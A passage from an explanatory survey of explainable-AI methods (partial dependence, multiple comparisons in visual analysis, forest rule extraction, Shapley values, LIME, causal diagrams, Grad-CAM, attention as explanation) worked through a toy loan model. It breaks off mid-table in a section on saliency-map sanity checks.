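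Changing one input while keeping everything else the same gives very strong evidence about the model, because that input must be responsible for any difference in the score. The What-If Tool, explAIner and similar tools let users do this on screen, and researchers apply the same logic inside neural networks by altering internal features.

The probes are much weaker evidence about the applicant's prospects. The score of 95 belongs to an imaginary person who has low debt and is otherwise identical. The real applicant may be unable to repay the debt, or may be able to repay it only by selling a business that provides most of their income, which would put them in the group that scores 85. A score of 85 is still enough for approval here, but in a model with more inputs and narrower margins, a side effect like this could cancel the benefit of repaying the debt. The lender might also retrain the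 model before the applicant returns.

The probes also don't show that repaying the debt would make this person more likely to repay a new loan. The model learned from differences between past borrowers, and those with low debt may have been reliable for other reasons.

Most of these doubts disappear if the applicant has already repaid the debt and only the lender's file is out of date. Entering the correct figure then shows the score the applicant should have received.

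### Averages over many cases

A partial dependence plot extends this kind of probe to everyone in the data. The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced it in 2001. To draw one for income, the software sets every applicant's income to "low", leaves their other inputs alone, runs the model and averages the scores. It then does the same with "high". In symbols,

*PD(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, cᵢ)*

where *f* is the model, *v* is the chosen value of income, *n* is the number of applicants and *cᵢ* stands for the other inputs of applicant *i*.

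Half of the lender's applicants have high debt. The average score is therefore (15 + 85)/2 = 50 with income set to low and (45 + 95)/2 = 70 with income set to high, so the plot is a line that rises by 20 points. This is correct as an average, but it hides that income raises the score three times as much for applicants with high debt. The low-income average also falls exactly on the approval threshold, so a reader might conclude that low earners are borderline cases, when they all score either 15 or 85. Drawing a separate line for each applicant avoids both problems, because the lines for applicants with high debt would run from 15 to 45 and the others from 85 to 95.

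Correlated inputs cause a more serious problem, because the direction of the plot can depend entirely on combinations that no real applicant has. Suppose half of the applicants still have high debt, but nobody with low debt has a high income. The model can still produce a score for low debt and high income, though no data from past applicants supports it. If that score were 5 instead of 95, every real applicant would get the same score as before, but the average for high income would be (45 + 5)/2 = 25 instead of 70, and the line would fall steeply instead of rising.

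An analyst can guard against this by plotting the inputs against each other to see which combinations occur. They can also use an accumulated local effects plot, which adds up the results of small changes made only to cases that already have similar values.

Correlation may also partly explain why sex ranked so low in the Titanic example. Schuler's software stores sex as two columns, one for male and one for female, and exactly one applies to each passenger. If the ranking method varied the columns separately, it tested passengers who were both male and female, or neither.

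That ranking relies on Sobol indices, which divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs. In the loan model, debt alone accounts for 88% of the variance in scores, income alone for 10% and the interaction between them for the remaining 2%. These figures are accurate, but they do not show that income never changes a decision.

### Patterns that are not there

The more charts people look at, the more likely they are to find a striking pattern that is due to chance, which statisticians call the multiple comparisons problem. In *Towards Sustainable Insights*, Binnig, De Stefani and colleagues give an absurd example from their own online survey, in which people who go to saunas were more likely to know that Mike Stonebraker, a database researcher, is not a character in *The Simpsons*.

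Suppose the analyst divides the applicants into 20 groups and checks whether the model makes unusually many errors in each. If the groups do not really differ and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Interactive tools increase this risk by making checks easy to run. Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, point out that a user can test many hypotheses in a few clicks without realising it.

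This problem affects only some claims about a model. The probe that moved the score from 45 to 95 will give the same result every time. But a claim that the model makes more mistakes about applicants from one town depends on which applicants happen to be in the data, and may not hold for the next hundred.

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) measured how often people mistake chance patterns for real ones in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*. They recruited 28 university students who had used data analysis tools and taken introductory statistics. Each student explored a dataset about either shoppers or sleep, with 300 or 1,000 records. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew which relationships were real. The students had up to 15 minutes to write down any reliable observations.

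The students reported 155 observations. On average, 62.5% of a student's observations were wrong. Nearly all the errors were false reports of a relationship or difference. Such reports were wrong 73.8% of the time, while reports that there was none were almost always right. The larger datasets did not produce significantly better results.

### Ways of checking

Zgraggen illustrates the possible checks with a fictional charity that sends its donors a different gift each year. An employee looks at ten years of random data and notices that unusually many new donors gave again in the year the gift was a USB drive. A statistical test on the same data gives a p-value of 0.028, which means that a difference this large would occur by chance only 2.8% of the time. The false discovery passes the test because this is below the usual 5% threshold.

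Collecting new data would expose the mistake. So would taking account of all ten years that the employee looked at, for example with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

*pₖ ≤ (k/m) · q*

where *k* is its place in the order and *q* is the share of false discoveries one is willing to accept. That result and all those before it count as discoveries. With ten comparisons and *q* at 5%, a single unusual year would need a p-value of 0.005 or less, so 0.028 is not nearly enough.

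The researchers tried all three checks on the students' observations. To find comparisons the students had made but not reported, they reviewed recordings of each session with the student, including a record of eye movements. They found another 620 comparisons, about 22 per student. Testing the reported observations on the same data reduced the share of false discoveries from 73.8% to 11.0%. Testing them on new data, or correcting for all the comparisons, reduced it to around 5 or 6%.

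Most of the improvement came from doing any formal test at all. This suggests that the students mainly had trouble judging by eye whether a difference was large enough to matter, and that the number of charts they looked at added to the problem.

Each remedy has a drawback. New data may be expensive or unobtainable. Setting aside part of the existing data leaves less for exploration and makes real effects harder to confirm. *VizRec* (2018) describes using a fresh sample for every chart as the safest method, but impractical when there are many charts. It adds that standard corrections assume a list of tests fixed in advance, whereas people exploring data choose each test based on the last one.

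Few people could write down every comparison they make, so Zgraggen added automatic tracking to Vizdom. The software guesses which hypothesis each chart tests and keeps a running budget for errors. Each test uses some of the budget, a discovery restores part of it, and a gauge shows how much is left. The guesses can be wrong because the software cannot easily distinguish comparing two averages from comparing the shapes of two distributions.

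A simpler measure is to show uncertainty in the charts themselves. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) object in *Odds and Insights* that the students were not shown this uncertainty and had no reason to be cautious, because they were not penalised for false observations. The researchers asked 180 people online to decide which of 12, 16 or 20 sales regions were profitable, using data from 20 of the 200 stores in each region. Participants earned 50 points for correctly marking a region as profitable and lost 150 for wrongly doing so.

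People who saw only dots for the individual stores made more false positives than an uncorrected statistical test. Those who saw the average with an interval around it, or a curve showing its likely values, made fewer, wrongly marking 10 to 15% of the regions as profitable. They still did worse than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and they did not become noticeably stricter as the number of charts increased.

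*To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories of graphical inference* (2021) questions whether exploration should be judged as a series of tests, arguing that this view emphasises what the statistician John Tukey called "rough confirmatory analysis". An analyst looking for ideas can tolerate many false leads if someone checks them later. But Pu and Kay (2018) recall in *The garden of forking paths in visualization* that Tukey also thought it "destructively foolish" to treat exploratory findings as confirmed. The analyst who spots a troublesome town should therefore look at new applicants from that town before changing the model.

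### Freedom and guidance

Some evidence fits the view that experts need freedom to explore while novices need guidance. The students explored freely and were mostly wrong. Sarma and colleagues contrast them with Battle and Heer's participants, who answered specific questions, such as which of four aircraft parts suffered the most damage, and got at most 25% wrong. Battle and Heer suggested that their participants did better because they were more proficient with data and had more focused tasks. Because the studies differed in both proficiency and tasks, the comparison cannot show which mattered, or how well proficient people would do when exploring freely.

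Guidance may also narrow what people notice. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which people who approached a dataset with specific hypotheses could miss otherwise obvious problems with the data. Similarly, a loan officer who works through a fixed set of on-screen questions about income and debt might never notice that the debt figure is a month old.

Guidance can even increase the number of false discoveries. Some tools recommend charts that look interesting, and *VizRec* warns that a system that searches without limit will eventually find such a chart in random data. Guidance that suggests more things to look at increases the number of comparisons, whereas narrowing the question reduces it.

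Zgraggen notes that even experts misinterpret standard measures of statistical accuracy. A credit specialist who knows a lot about loans but little about statistics would need freedom to choose questions and help judging the answers. The studies support showing uncertainty to everyone more strongly than they support giving experts and novices different tools.

### When the criteria change

So far the lender's goal has been fixed, and the analyst has only had to find out how the model pursues it. *DARE* (Chatzimparmpas and Dimara, 2026) considers decisions in which people work out what they want as they go along. One of its examples is a bank analyst deciding which clients to report for suspected money laundering while criminals change their methods and regulators change their interpretations.

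The name stands for four principles. Deliberation means people can discuss and revise the criteria, and agency means people, not algorithms, have the final say over them. Resilience means the system remains useful when data are missing or goals shift. Empathy means designing with the people who make the decisions and those affected by them.

The proposed system works in a loop that revises the criteria themselves:

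1. The analyst writes provisional rules, such as flagging repeated small transfers within three days. They might also sketch a suspicious flow of money on a diagram of accounts.
2. Software turns each rule into a small program that labels transactions.
3. A statistical model combines the labels, estimating how reliable each rule is. The display shows where rules agree, where they conflict and which cases none of them covers.
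4. The software groups related rules under a broader concept, such as splitting up payments to avoid attention, and may suggest new rules.
5. The analyst accepts, changes or rejects the results and starts again. For example, they might decide that the regular timing of transfers matters more than their size.

In this design, the analyst learns how the system reasons by watching its rules develop, so they do not need a separate method to reconstruct that reasoning afterwards. This applies only to the rules, because the proposal also uses neural networks to extend them to new cases, and those networks are no easier to interpret than any others.

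Chatzimparmpas and Dimara tried part of the process on a public dataset of about five million transactions, 0.1% of them labelled as laundering. A language model turned a written rule about money returning to its original account into a program that flagged 1.92% of the transactions in a sample. If laundering was equally rare in the sample, at most about one in 19 flags could have been correct. The trial showed that software can carry out the steps, but it did not test whether the software helps people make better decisions.

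Chatzimparmpas and Dimara expect that people without technical training may find the rules abstract, and that users may accept flawed suggestions and drift from what they originally meant without noticing. False discoveries are also a risk, because a team makes another comparison every time it revises its rules after looking at the same transactions. It would need to set aside some confirmed cases to test whether the latest rules are better than the first.

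## How can a decision be followed through trees, rules and scores?

A person can follow a decision through a small decision tree by looking at a drawing of it. But many models combine hundreds of trees, and a drawing of them all would be unreadable, so software has to summarise the decision first. It can present the trees' questions and answers as written rules, or give each input a score for how far it moved the result.

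### One tree

Highlighting the refused applicant's path through the loan tree shows how it leads to 45, but not whether many other people took the same path.

*BaobabView* (van den Elzen and van Wijk, 2011) shows this as well by turning the lines into bands. The width of each band is proportional to the number of cases that pass along it, and coloured strips within it show the true classes of those cases. If a lender ran 1,000 past borrowers through the loan tree and each split divided them equally, one wide band would divide into two bands of 500 and then four of 250. If repaid loans and defaults had different colours, a strip of repaid loans leading to a refusal would represent good customers whom the model would turn away.

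The bands are most useful when a tree is too large to read question by question. Van den Elzen and van Wijk displayed a tree with 154 nodes that predicts where in the body a cancer began. Thick bands that hardly divided showed that lung and breast tumours were easy to tell from the rest. The strips for stomach and rectum tumours stayed mixed together, which showed that the tree had trouble separating them. The tree also often misclassified stomach tumours as ovarian, which is a reason to double-check any case it labels ovarian.

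People can also use the tool to build a tree that is small enough to follow. Van den Elzen and van Wijk built one to classify patches of outdoor photographs, choosing most of the splits by hand. Their tree had 29 nodes, used 6 inputs and was right 93.2% of the time. A standard algorithm produced a tree that was right 94.5% of the time, but it had 75 nodes and used 12 inputs. Three experts in decision trees liked the tool, though van den Elzen and van Wijk did not run a formal user study.

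Unusual cases are hard to follow in such a diagram because the bands that represent them may be too thin to see. The plain path would be more useful to an applicant in a rare group.

### Hundreds of trees

A random forest is a collection of trees that vote on the answer, each built from a different random sample of the data. In boosted trees, a related type of model, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and the model adds up the scores from all the trees. A random forest of 200 trees would give the refused applicant 200 paths. Some might end in approval, and the decision would depend on the count of votes rather than on any single path.

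Any path from the top of a tree to one of its ends can be written as a rule, such as "if debt is high and income is high, refuse". *RuleExplorer* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a forest of 200 trees for approving credit cards. The forest contained 7,085 rules, although it had learned from only about 500 applicants. A model for predicting share prices had 81,000 rules.

*iForest*, by Zhao, Wu and colleagues, keeps all the paths for a case but summarises them. Its display draws each path as a dot, with similar paths close together, and the user circles a group to see its combined conditions. In one example, two paths both require input A to be below 0.5, but one requires input C to be between 1.5 and 3.5 and the other requires it to be above 2.5. The summary shows the shared condition on A and the overlap in C between 2.5 and 3.5. A vertical bar marks the case's own value, so the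 user can see how close it is to falling outside the range. Ten people tried the system in a qualitative study. Because the dots' positions come from a projection, an apparent cluster may be an artefact.

*Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) describes a system that groups trees with similar rules and predictions, so users can see how the forest generally works without studying each tree. *VisRuler* (2021), by Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, shows distinct decision paths instead of trees. It displays paths from a random forest and from boosted trees together, because one model may contain a rule that the other lacks.

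A more drastic approach is to use a surrogate, in this case a short list of rules that imitates the model. Ming, Qu and Bertini (2018), in *RuleMatrix*, do this in four steps:

1. Estimate how the inputs vary together in the training data.
2. Generate imaginary cases that follow the same pattern.
3. Run the original model on them.
4. Fit a list of rules to the model's answers, not to the true ones.

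One display gives each rule a row and each input a column, with a shaded box showing the range of values the rule requires. The columns make it easy to compare what different rules require of the same input. The rules apply in order, so the fifth covers only cases that the first four did not match, and a flow diagram beside the rows shows how many cases are left at each point.

The display also gives each rule's fidelity, the share of cases in which it agrees with the original model. In tests on seven datasets, complete lists of rules agreed with neural networks and another hard-to-read type of model on 87 to 98% of cases. As with any surrogate, a list can give the same answers as the original model but reach them differently.

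Ming and colleagues asked nine people, six of them graduate students in computer science, about a matrix showing 20 rules that imitated a diabetes model. They gave 120 correct answers out of 126, which suggests that people with this background can read the matrix. Ming and colleagues did not compare the matrix with another display, and they have not tested whether people can understand lists of 60 rules or more.

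### Looking for the odd rules

Li and colleagues take rules directly from the trees in a forest and show 80 at a time. Their software chooses rules that together imitate the forest, with some preference for anomalous ones. Choosing only the rules that best reproduce the forest's usual answers would leave out rare rules, which often reveal mistakes. Each rule's anomaly score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that a simple statistical model assigns to the rule's outcome given its conditions. A rule that approves unemployed people with low incomes scores highly because most rules with similar conditions lead to refusal. Selecting a rule shows hidden rules that resemble it.

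On new cases, the 80 rules agreed with the credit card forest 95.4% of the time, so they would give a different answer for about one applicant in 22. A list of the same length made with RuleMatrix agreed 95.0% of the time. The gap was wider for a boosted model with 30,458 rules and seven possible answers, with agreement of 94.7%, compared with 83.9% for RuleMatrix.

A bank account manager and a data scientist used the tool to examine the credit card forest. The most anomalous rule approved young, single, unemployed people with modest incomes. It covered only one applicant, supposedly an 18-year-old with ten years of work experience, and the manager concluded that the approval in the training data was a mistake. The next rule seemed to approve applicants for having a driving licence, but most of them also had clean credit records and reasonable incomes, which were probably the real reasons.

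After they corrected labels, added data and retrained the forest, its accuracy rose from 83.6% to 88.6%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the test cases were synthetic and the same two people had labelled them. A forest that had learned more of their opinions would score better whether or not those opinions were right.

### Dividing up the score

Rules state which conditions an applicant met, but not how much each condition mattered. Attribution methods give each input a number of points instead. In the loan example, as noted earlier, the points depend on which fact about the applicant comes first. One way to arrive at a single answer is to average the two orders:

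| Order | Before any fact | After the first | After both | Debt's share | Income's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 60 | 30 | 45 | −30 | +15 |
| Income first | 60 | 70 | 45 | −25 | +10 |
| Average of the two | | | | −27.5 | +12.5 |

The score of 30 is the average for everyone with high debt, and 70 is the average for everyone with high income. The order matters because income adds more to the score when debt is high.

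The averages in the last row are called Shapley values, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. They add up to −15, the difference between the average score and the applicant's. For a model with *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]*

The sum covers every set *S* of inputs that does not include *i*, and *|S|* is the number of inputs in the set. *v(S)* is the average score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do among all applicants. The second bracket is therefore the change from revealing input *i* once the inputs in *S* are known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those inputs come before *i*. With two inputs, each share is a half, and debt's value is

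*½ (30 − 60) + ½ (45 − 70) = −27.5*

Shapley proved that no other division meets a short list of reasonable conditions, such as that the shares must add up to the total and that a player who never makes a difference must get nothing. This is a good reason to prefer the average to either order alone. The proof does not show that the numbers describe steps in the model, and the loan tree has no step that subtracts 27.5.

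With 20 inputs, the formula covers more than 500,000 sets for each input, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. SHAP, a widely used family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, includes faster alternatives. KernelSHAP works with any model and estimates the values from a sample of combinations. TreeSHAP uses the structure of trees to calculate the values efficiently.

### The waterfall chart

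A waterfall chart shows these numbers as bars along a scale of scores. For the applicant, it starts at the average of 60. The bar for debt runs left from 60 to 32.5, and the bar for income runs right from there to 45. Bars that lower the score are a different colour from bars that raise it.

The chart's bars are not steps in the decision, although together they look like a path. Software usually orders them by size, not by the order of the model's questions. The two bars meet at 32.5, but no group of applicants has that average score, and the tree never produces that number. The chart also omits the threshold of 50 unless someone adds it, and even then a reader could not tell that income never changes a decision.

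The bars compare the applicant with the average person, so they do not show what would happen if the applicant's debt or income changed, though they are easy to misread that way. Removing the debt bar would seem to raise the score from 45 to 72.5, but the model gives 95 to someone with low debt and high income. Removing the income bar would seem to lower it to 32.5, but the model gives 15 to someone with high debt and low income. Showing the effect of a change requires a counterfactual, which compares the applicant with a changed version of themselves.

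The bars therefore depend on who counts as average. If the lender compares the applicant only with people it approved, the chart starts at 90, debt accounts for −55 and income for +10. The model and the decision haven't changed, but debt now looks twice as damaging. A lender that publishes such a chart should state the comparison group on it.

### Working through a causal diagram

*Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) presents a diagram for people who want to know what they could change and what would happen if they did. Arrows run from causes to effects and finally to the outcome, and each input has a dial. In an example about house prices, an area's distance from the city affects how industrial it is, which affects property tax, which affects the price.

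The diagram is itself the model. It calculates the outcome from its direct causes alone, each multiplied by a weight estimated from data:

*outcome = β₁ · cause₁ + β₂ · cause₂ + …*

The model estimates the intermediate quantities from their own causes. If the user turns the dial for industry, property tax changes, and the price changes with it. If the user first fixes property tax at 300, the arrows leading into it fade, because industry can no longer affect the price through tax.

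If a diagram like this had an arrow from repayment to income, it would show a score of 85 instead of 95 to the applicant who has to sell a business to repay the debt.

Hoque and Mueller compared the diagram with SHAP in a study of 18 people aged 19 to 35 without machine learning expertise. Each person used both displays, one with housing data and the other with diabetes data. The SHAP display had boxes for changing the inputs, a bar chart of their overall importance and a force plot, which takes the contributions shown in a waterfall chart and places them end to end in a single bar. Both displays explained the same causal model. A typical task was to lower a house price from $35,000 to $25,000 with as few and as small changes as possible.

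| Measure | SHAP | Causal diagram | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to inputs that could not affect the outcome | 5.68 | 3.00 | Yes |
| All changes | 12.74 | 10.21 | No |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.34 | 6.11 | Yes |

The diagram reduced wasted changes by 47%, but people did not finish faster or trust the model more. People using SHAP kept adjusting inputs that the chart showed as contributing nothing, partly because they thought those inputs might matter later or act through other inputs.

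The result is good evidence that people learn something from a drawing of the links between inputs that they don't learn from a list of contributions. But the comparison favoured the diagram, because its faded or missing arrows marked exactly the inputs that the study counted as wasted effort. The model was also itself a causal diagram. A random forest has no such diagram to show, so the study doesn't establish how people would do with that kind of model.

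Advice drawn from the display is reliable only if the arrows are correct. Software can propose arrows from data, but several diagrams may fit the same data, and Hoque and Mueller rely on an expert to choose between them. An unrecorded common cause can also make an arrow misleading. If a declining local economy both raised taxes and lowered house prices, the diagram would wrongly suggest that cutting taxes would make houses much more expensive. The diagram would still match the model, which calculates prices from those arrows, but if a homeowner or council acted on it, prices would not rise as much as it suggested. Hoque and Mueller also limit the diagram to about seven variables, while many real decisions involve hundreds.

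### Why explanation methods disagree

LIME, another popular attribution method, explains a decision by fitting a simple formula to the model's scores for similar cases. It makes altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on each and finds the formula that best matches the resulting scores, giving more weight to copies that closely resemble the original. Each input in the formula adds or subtracts a fixed number of points.

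The loan model allows only four versions of an applicant, so one can work out the formula by hand. If all four versions have equal weight, high debt contributes −60 points and high income +20. These values approach −50 and +30 as the less similar versions are given less weight.

| Method | Debt | Income | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | −27.5 | +12.5 | This applicant with the average applicant |
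| LIME, all copies equal | −60 | +20 | High with low values, across all applicants |
| LIME, nearest copies only | −50 | +30 | High with low values, close to this applicant |

All of these numbers are correct, because each method measures something different about the same four scores. Every method shows that debt hurt the applicant and income helped, but debt looks three times as important as income in one row and less than twice as important in another. The loan model has only one small interaction between its inputs. Larger models have many, along with sharp thresholds and combinations of inputs for which there is little data, so the methods can also differ on whether an input helped or hurt.

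Researchers call conflict between explanation methods the disagreement problem. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues interviewed practising data scientists for a 2022 paper and found that the methods often disagree in everyday work. The data scientists had no streamlined way to make sense of the differences.

Kathirgamanathan and colleagues cite evidence that SHAP and LIME can give very different explanations for similar cases, and that someone can design a model to fool both methods. Both run the model on artificial inputs, so a dishonest developer could build a model that recognises such inputs and treats them fairly while discriminating against real applicants.

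### Putting the methods side by side

XALIGN displays rules and three attribution methods for the same random forest. Each method has a grid with a row for each input and a column for each range of its values. Red means values in that range make the selected answer more likely on average, and blue means less likely. A square on top of the colour shows how many of the forest's rules for that answer involve the range.

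The first case study uses a standard dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants and a forest of 200 trees. TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME broadly agreed that long loans and large amounts made a "bad risk" prediction more likely, and the rules generally supported this. In all three, being very young raised the predicted risk. TreeSHAP and LIME also showed a lower predicted risk for several older age groups, but KernelSHAP showed almost no effect for them. The three attribution methods agreed on the effect of having other instalment plans, but the rules indicated the opposite effect.

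In the second case study, a forest of 100 trees sorted 2,148 weather events by whether ice in the clouds appeared in a weather model, in observations or in both. The three attribution methods showed nearly the same patterns, differing mainly in strength. The rules were harder to match with the attributions. For instance, many rules used an event's minimum height, although that feature had weak attributions.

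Such a mismatch need not be a contradiction, because the number of rules that mention an input is a poor guide to its effect. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues explain that a question deep in a tree may appear in many rules but affect very few cases. The loan tree also has two rules for refusal, one for low income and one for high, so a count would make income seem irrelevant, yet the Shapley values give it 12.5 points. Both results are correct because the rules give only the decision, which income never changes, while the Shapley values measure income's effect on the score.

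### Does it help to see the disagreement?

Kathirgamanathan and colleagues treat disagreement as a warning to investigate further before relying on an explanation. They tested the display in individual sessions with two visualisation experts and a meteorological data specialist. All three agreed that they could identify the inputs driving the predictions and that the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much. Only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. The meteorological specialist, who knew less about explanation methods, had more trouble relating the rules to the attributions.

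The sessions did not compare the display with any other, or measure whether anyone became better at deciding when to trust the forest. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues left for future work the last step of their process, in which experts resolve contradictions and improve the data or model. The evidence therefore shows that a few specialists welcome the warning, but not that they can make much use of it.

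There is still a strong case for showing disagreement between explanation methods to an analyst, who can check whether the methods measure different things, look for gaps in the data, or change an input and run the model again. Seeing several methods also makes it harder to pick whichever explanation looks best. But agreement can be falsely reassuring. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues add that even agreement among all the methods would not show that the model is correct or fair.

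The refused applicant cannot do any of these checks. If shown three charts in which high debt lowers the score by 27.5, 50 and 60 points, they might dismiss all three or believe the one they like best. The lender would do better to investigate the disagreement first and then tell the applicant something that does not depend on the choice of method, such as that the same application with low debt would have scored 95.

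## What do heatmaps over an image or a text show?

A waterfall chart works for a loan application because each bar stands for something people recognise, such as debt. But a neural network receives a colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high as about 150,000 numbers, none of which means much to a viewer. A heatmap instead colours each pixel of the image, or each word of a text, according to its attribution.

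### Gradients

The simplest method measures how sensitive the network's score is to each pixel. If *S* is the score for one answer, such as "cat", and *xᵢ* is the brightness of pixel *i*, the attribution is the gradient

*Eᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ*

which is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter.

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the score is *S = 4x₁ + x₂*. The gradients are 4 and 1, so a gradient map gives the first pixel the stronger colour in every image, even one where that pixel is almost black. If *x₁* is 0.1 and *x₂* is 0.9, the first pixel adds 0.4 to the score and the second adds 0.9. A method called gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, so it ranks the second pixel first. Both maps are correct, but the gradient map shows how a small change in each pixel would affect the score, while the gradient × input map shows how much each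 pixel added to this particular score.

Gradients can also miss a pixel that matters. Suppose a score rises as *S = 2x* until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. At a brightness of 0.8 the gradient is zero, although the pixel is responsible for the whole score. Integrated gradients, another method, adds up the gradients on the way from a baseline image *b*, usually a black one, to the real image:

*IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt*

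In this example the gradient is 2 for the first five-eighths of the way and 0 after that, so the attribution is 0.8 × 2 × 5/8 = 1, the full score.

Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, which produces crisp, detailed pictures. But when a photograph shows both a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" looks almost the same as the map for "dog".

### Grad-CAM

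Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, set out to make maps that differ between answers. Their method is for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces an internal map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern appears in each place. Grad-CAM takes the internal maps from the last convolutional layer and works in two steps:

1. It gives each map *Aᵏ* a weight, the average gradient of the score *y* over the map's *Z* positions: *αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ*.
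2. It adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative results with zero: *L = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ)*.

Suppose two internal maps have four positions each. One responds to pointed ears and has a weight of 0.5 for "cat". The other responds to floppy ears and has a weight of −1.

| Position | Pointed ears | Floppy ears | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
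| Bottom left | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The strong evidence against "cat" at the bottom left looks the same as the balanced evidence at the top right. Kindlmann and Scheidegger call this a confuser in their algebraic tests. Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradients to make a second map, which shows the evidence against an answer.

Averaging can also put heat in the wrong place. The weight of 0.5 could come from a gradient of 2 at the top left and 0 everywhere else. The heatmap would still highlight the bottom right, even though stronger signs of a pointed ear there would not change the score.

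To check Grad-CAM against the network itself, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images and recorded how much the network's score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the heatmaps was 0.25 for Grad-CAM and 0.17 for Guided Backpropagation, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Grad-CAM was therefore more faithful by this measure, but neither method's maps closely matched the effect of covering the patches.

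### A place and not a reason

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap would show only which parts of the input influenced the decision. If it highlights a cat's head, the network may have responded to the ears, the whiskers, the texture of the fur or the outline of the head. The heatmap doesn't show which of these the network used or what its later layers did with it. Finding that out requires tracing the steps between layers.

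In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a cat and a dog, after which a network was more than 99.99% confident that the photograph showed an airliner. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat, although the network now gave that answer a probability of almost zero. The researchers count this as robustness, but it also means that a heatmap can look convincing for an answer the network has rejected, so a sensible map may imply little about the decision.

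### Attention over text

Heatmaps over text often show attention weights instead of gradients. Attention is a part of many language-processing networks that sets how much each word contributes to a combined summary. The network stores a list of numbers *hₜ* for each word, gives each word a weight *αₜ* so that the weights add up to 1, and computes the summary *h = Σ αₜhₜ*, which later calculations use. Because the weights are part of the network, they look like a ready-made explanation.

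But a large weight need not mean a large influence. Suppose a network that rates film reviews gives "the" a weight of 0.7 and "waste" a weight of 0.3. If the numbers stored for "the" count as 0 and those for "waste" count as −5, the rating is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−5) = −1.5. A heatmap of these weights would colour "the" most strongly, although the whole rating came from "waste".

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether changing a network's attention weights changes its predictions. In one negative film review, the network gave a high weight to "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" and left the prediction unchanged at 0.01, on a scale where 0 is negative. Randomly shuffling the weights typically moved the prediction by only 0.006.

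They also compared how attention and gradients rank words across whole datasets, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For film reviews, the correlation was 0.37 in a recurrent network, which passes information between words, and about 0.65 in a simpler network that processes each word separately. One likely reason for the gap is that the numbers a recurrent network stores for "was" may already carry information about "waste".

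Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the alternative weights were artificial. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights directly, separately for each text, whereas a real network computes them with a component trained together with the rest of the network. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. For some of the tasks, attention hardly mattered. For example, giving every word equal weight lowered the score for sorting news articles only from 0.964 to 0.960, so shuffling the weights on that task could not show much.

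They then trained a simple model that processes each word separately and made it use attention weights from other sources. One set came from an adversary, a network trained to make the same predictions as the original while using very different attention weights. The scores below account for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes in hospital records | Film reviews |
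|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| The original network's attention | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| The adversary's attention | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights clearly contained useful information about which words matter, and more of it than the adversary's weights did. On a third task, telling two kinds of anaemia apart, the adversary's weights worked just as well. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training an adversary in the same way failed for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, so how easily attention weights can be replaced depends on the task.

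Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the finding that attention correlates poorly with other measures of importance, so the two papers are largely compatible. Attention is a reasonable hint about which words are informative, but a poor measure of how much each word affected the output.

Attention maps are harder to interpret in current language models because each layer has many attention units, called heads, each with its own weights. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers removed heads to see the effect. Heads that put high weights on neighbouring words were among the least important, while heads that responded to rare words had lower average weights but were essential for unusual inputs. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the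 original dispute was mostly about models that classify text. To extend the question to models that write text, it redistributes 16 to 24% of the attention and checks whether the output changes as predicted. It still describes the status of attention as contested.

### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test of faithfulness for image heatmaps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This removes what the network learned about birds, so a heatmap that explained why the original network recognised a bird should change.

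| Method | What happened to the map |
|---|---|
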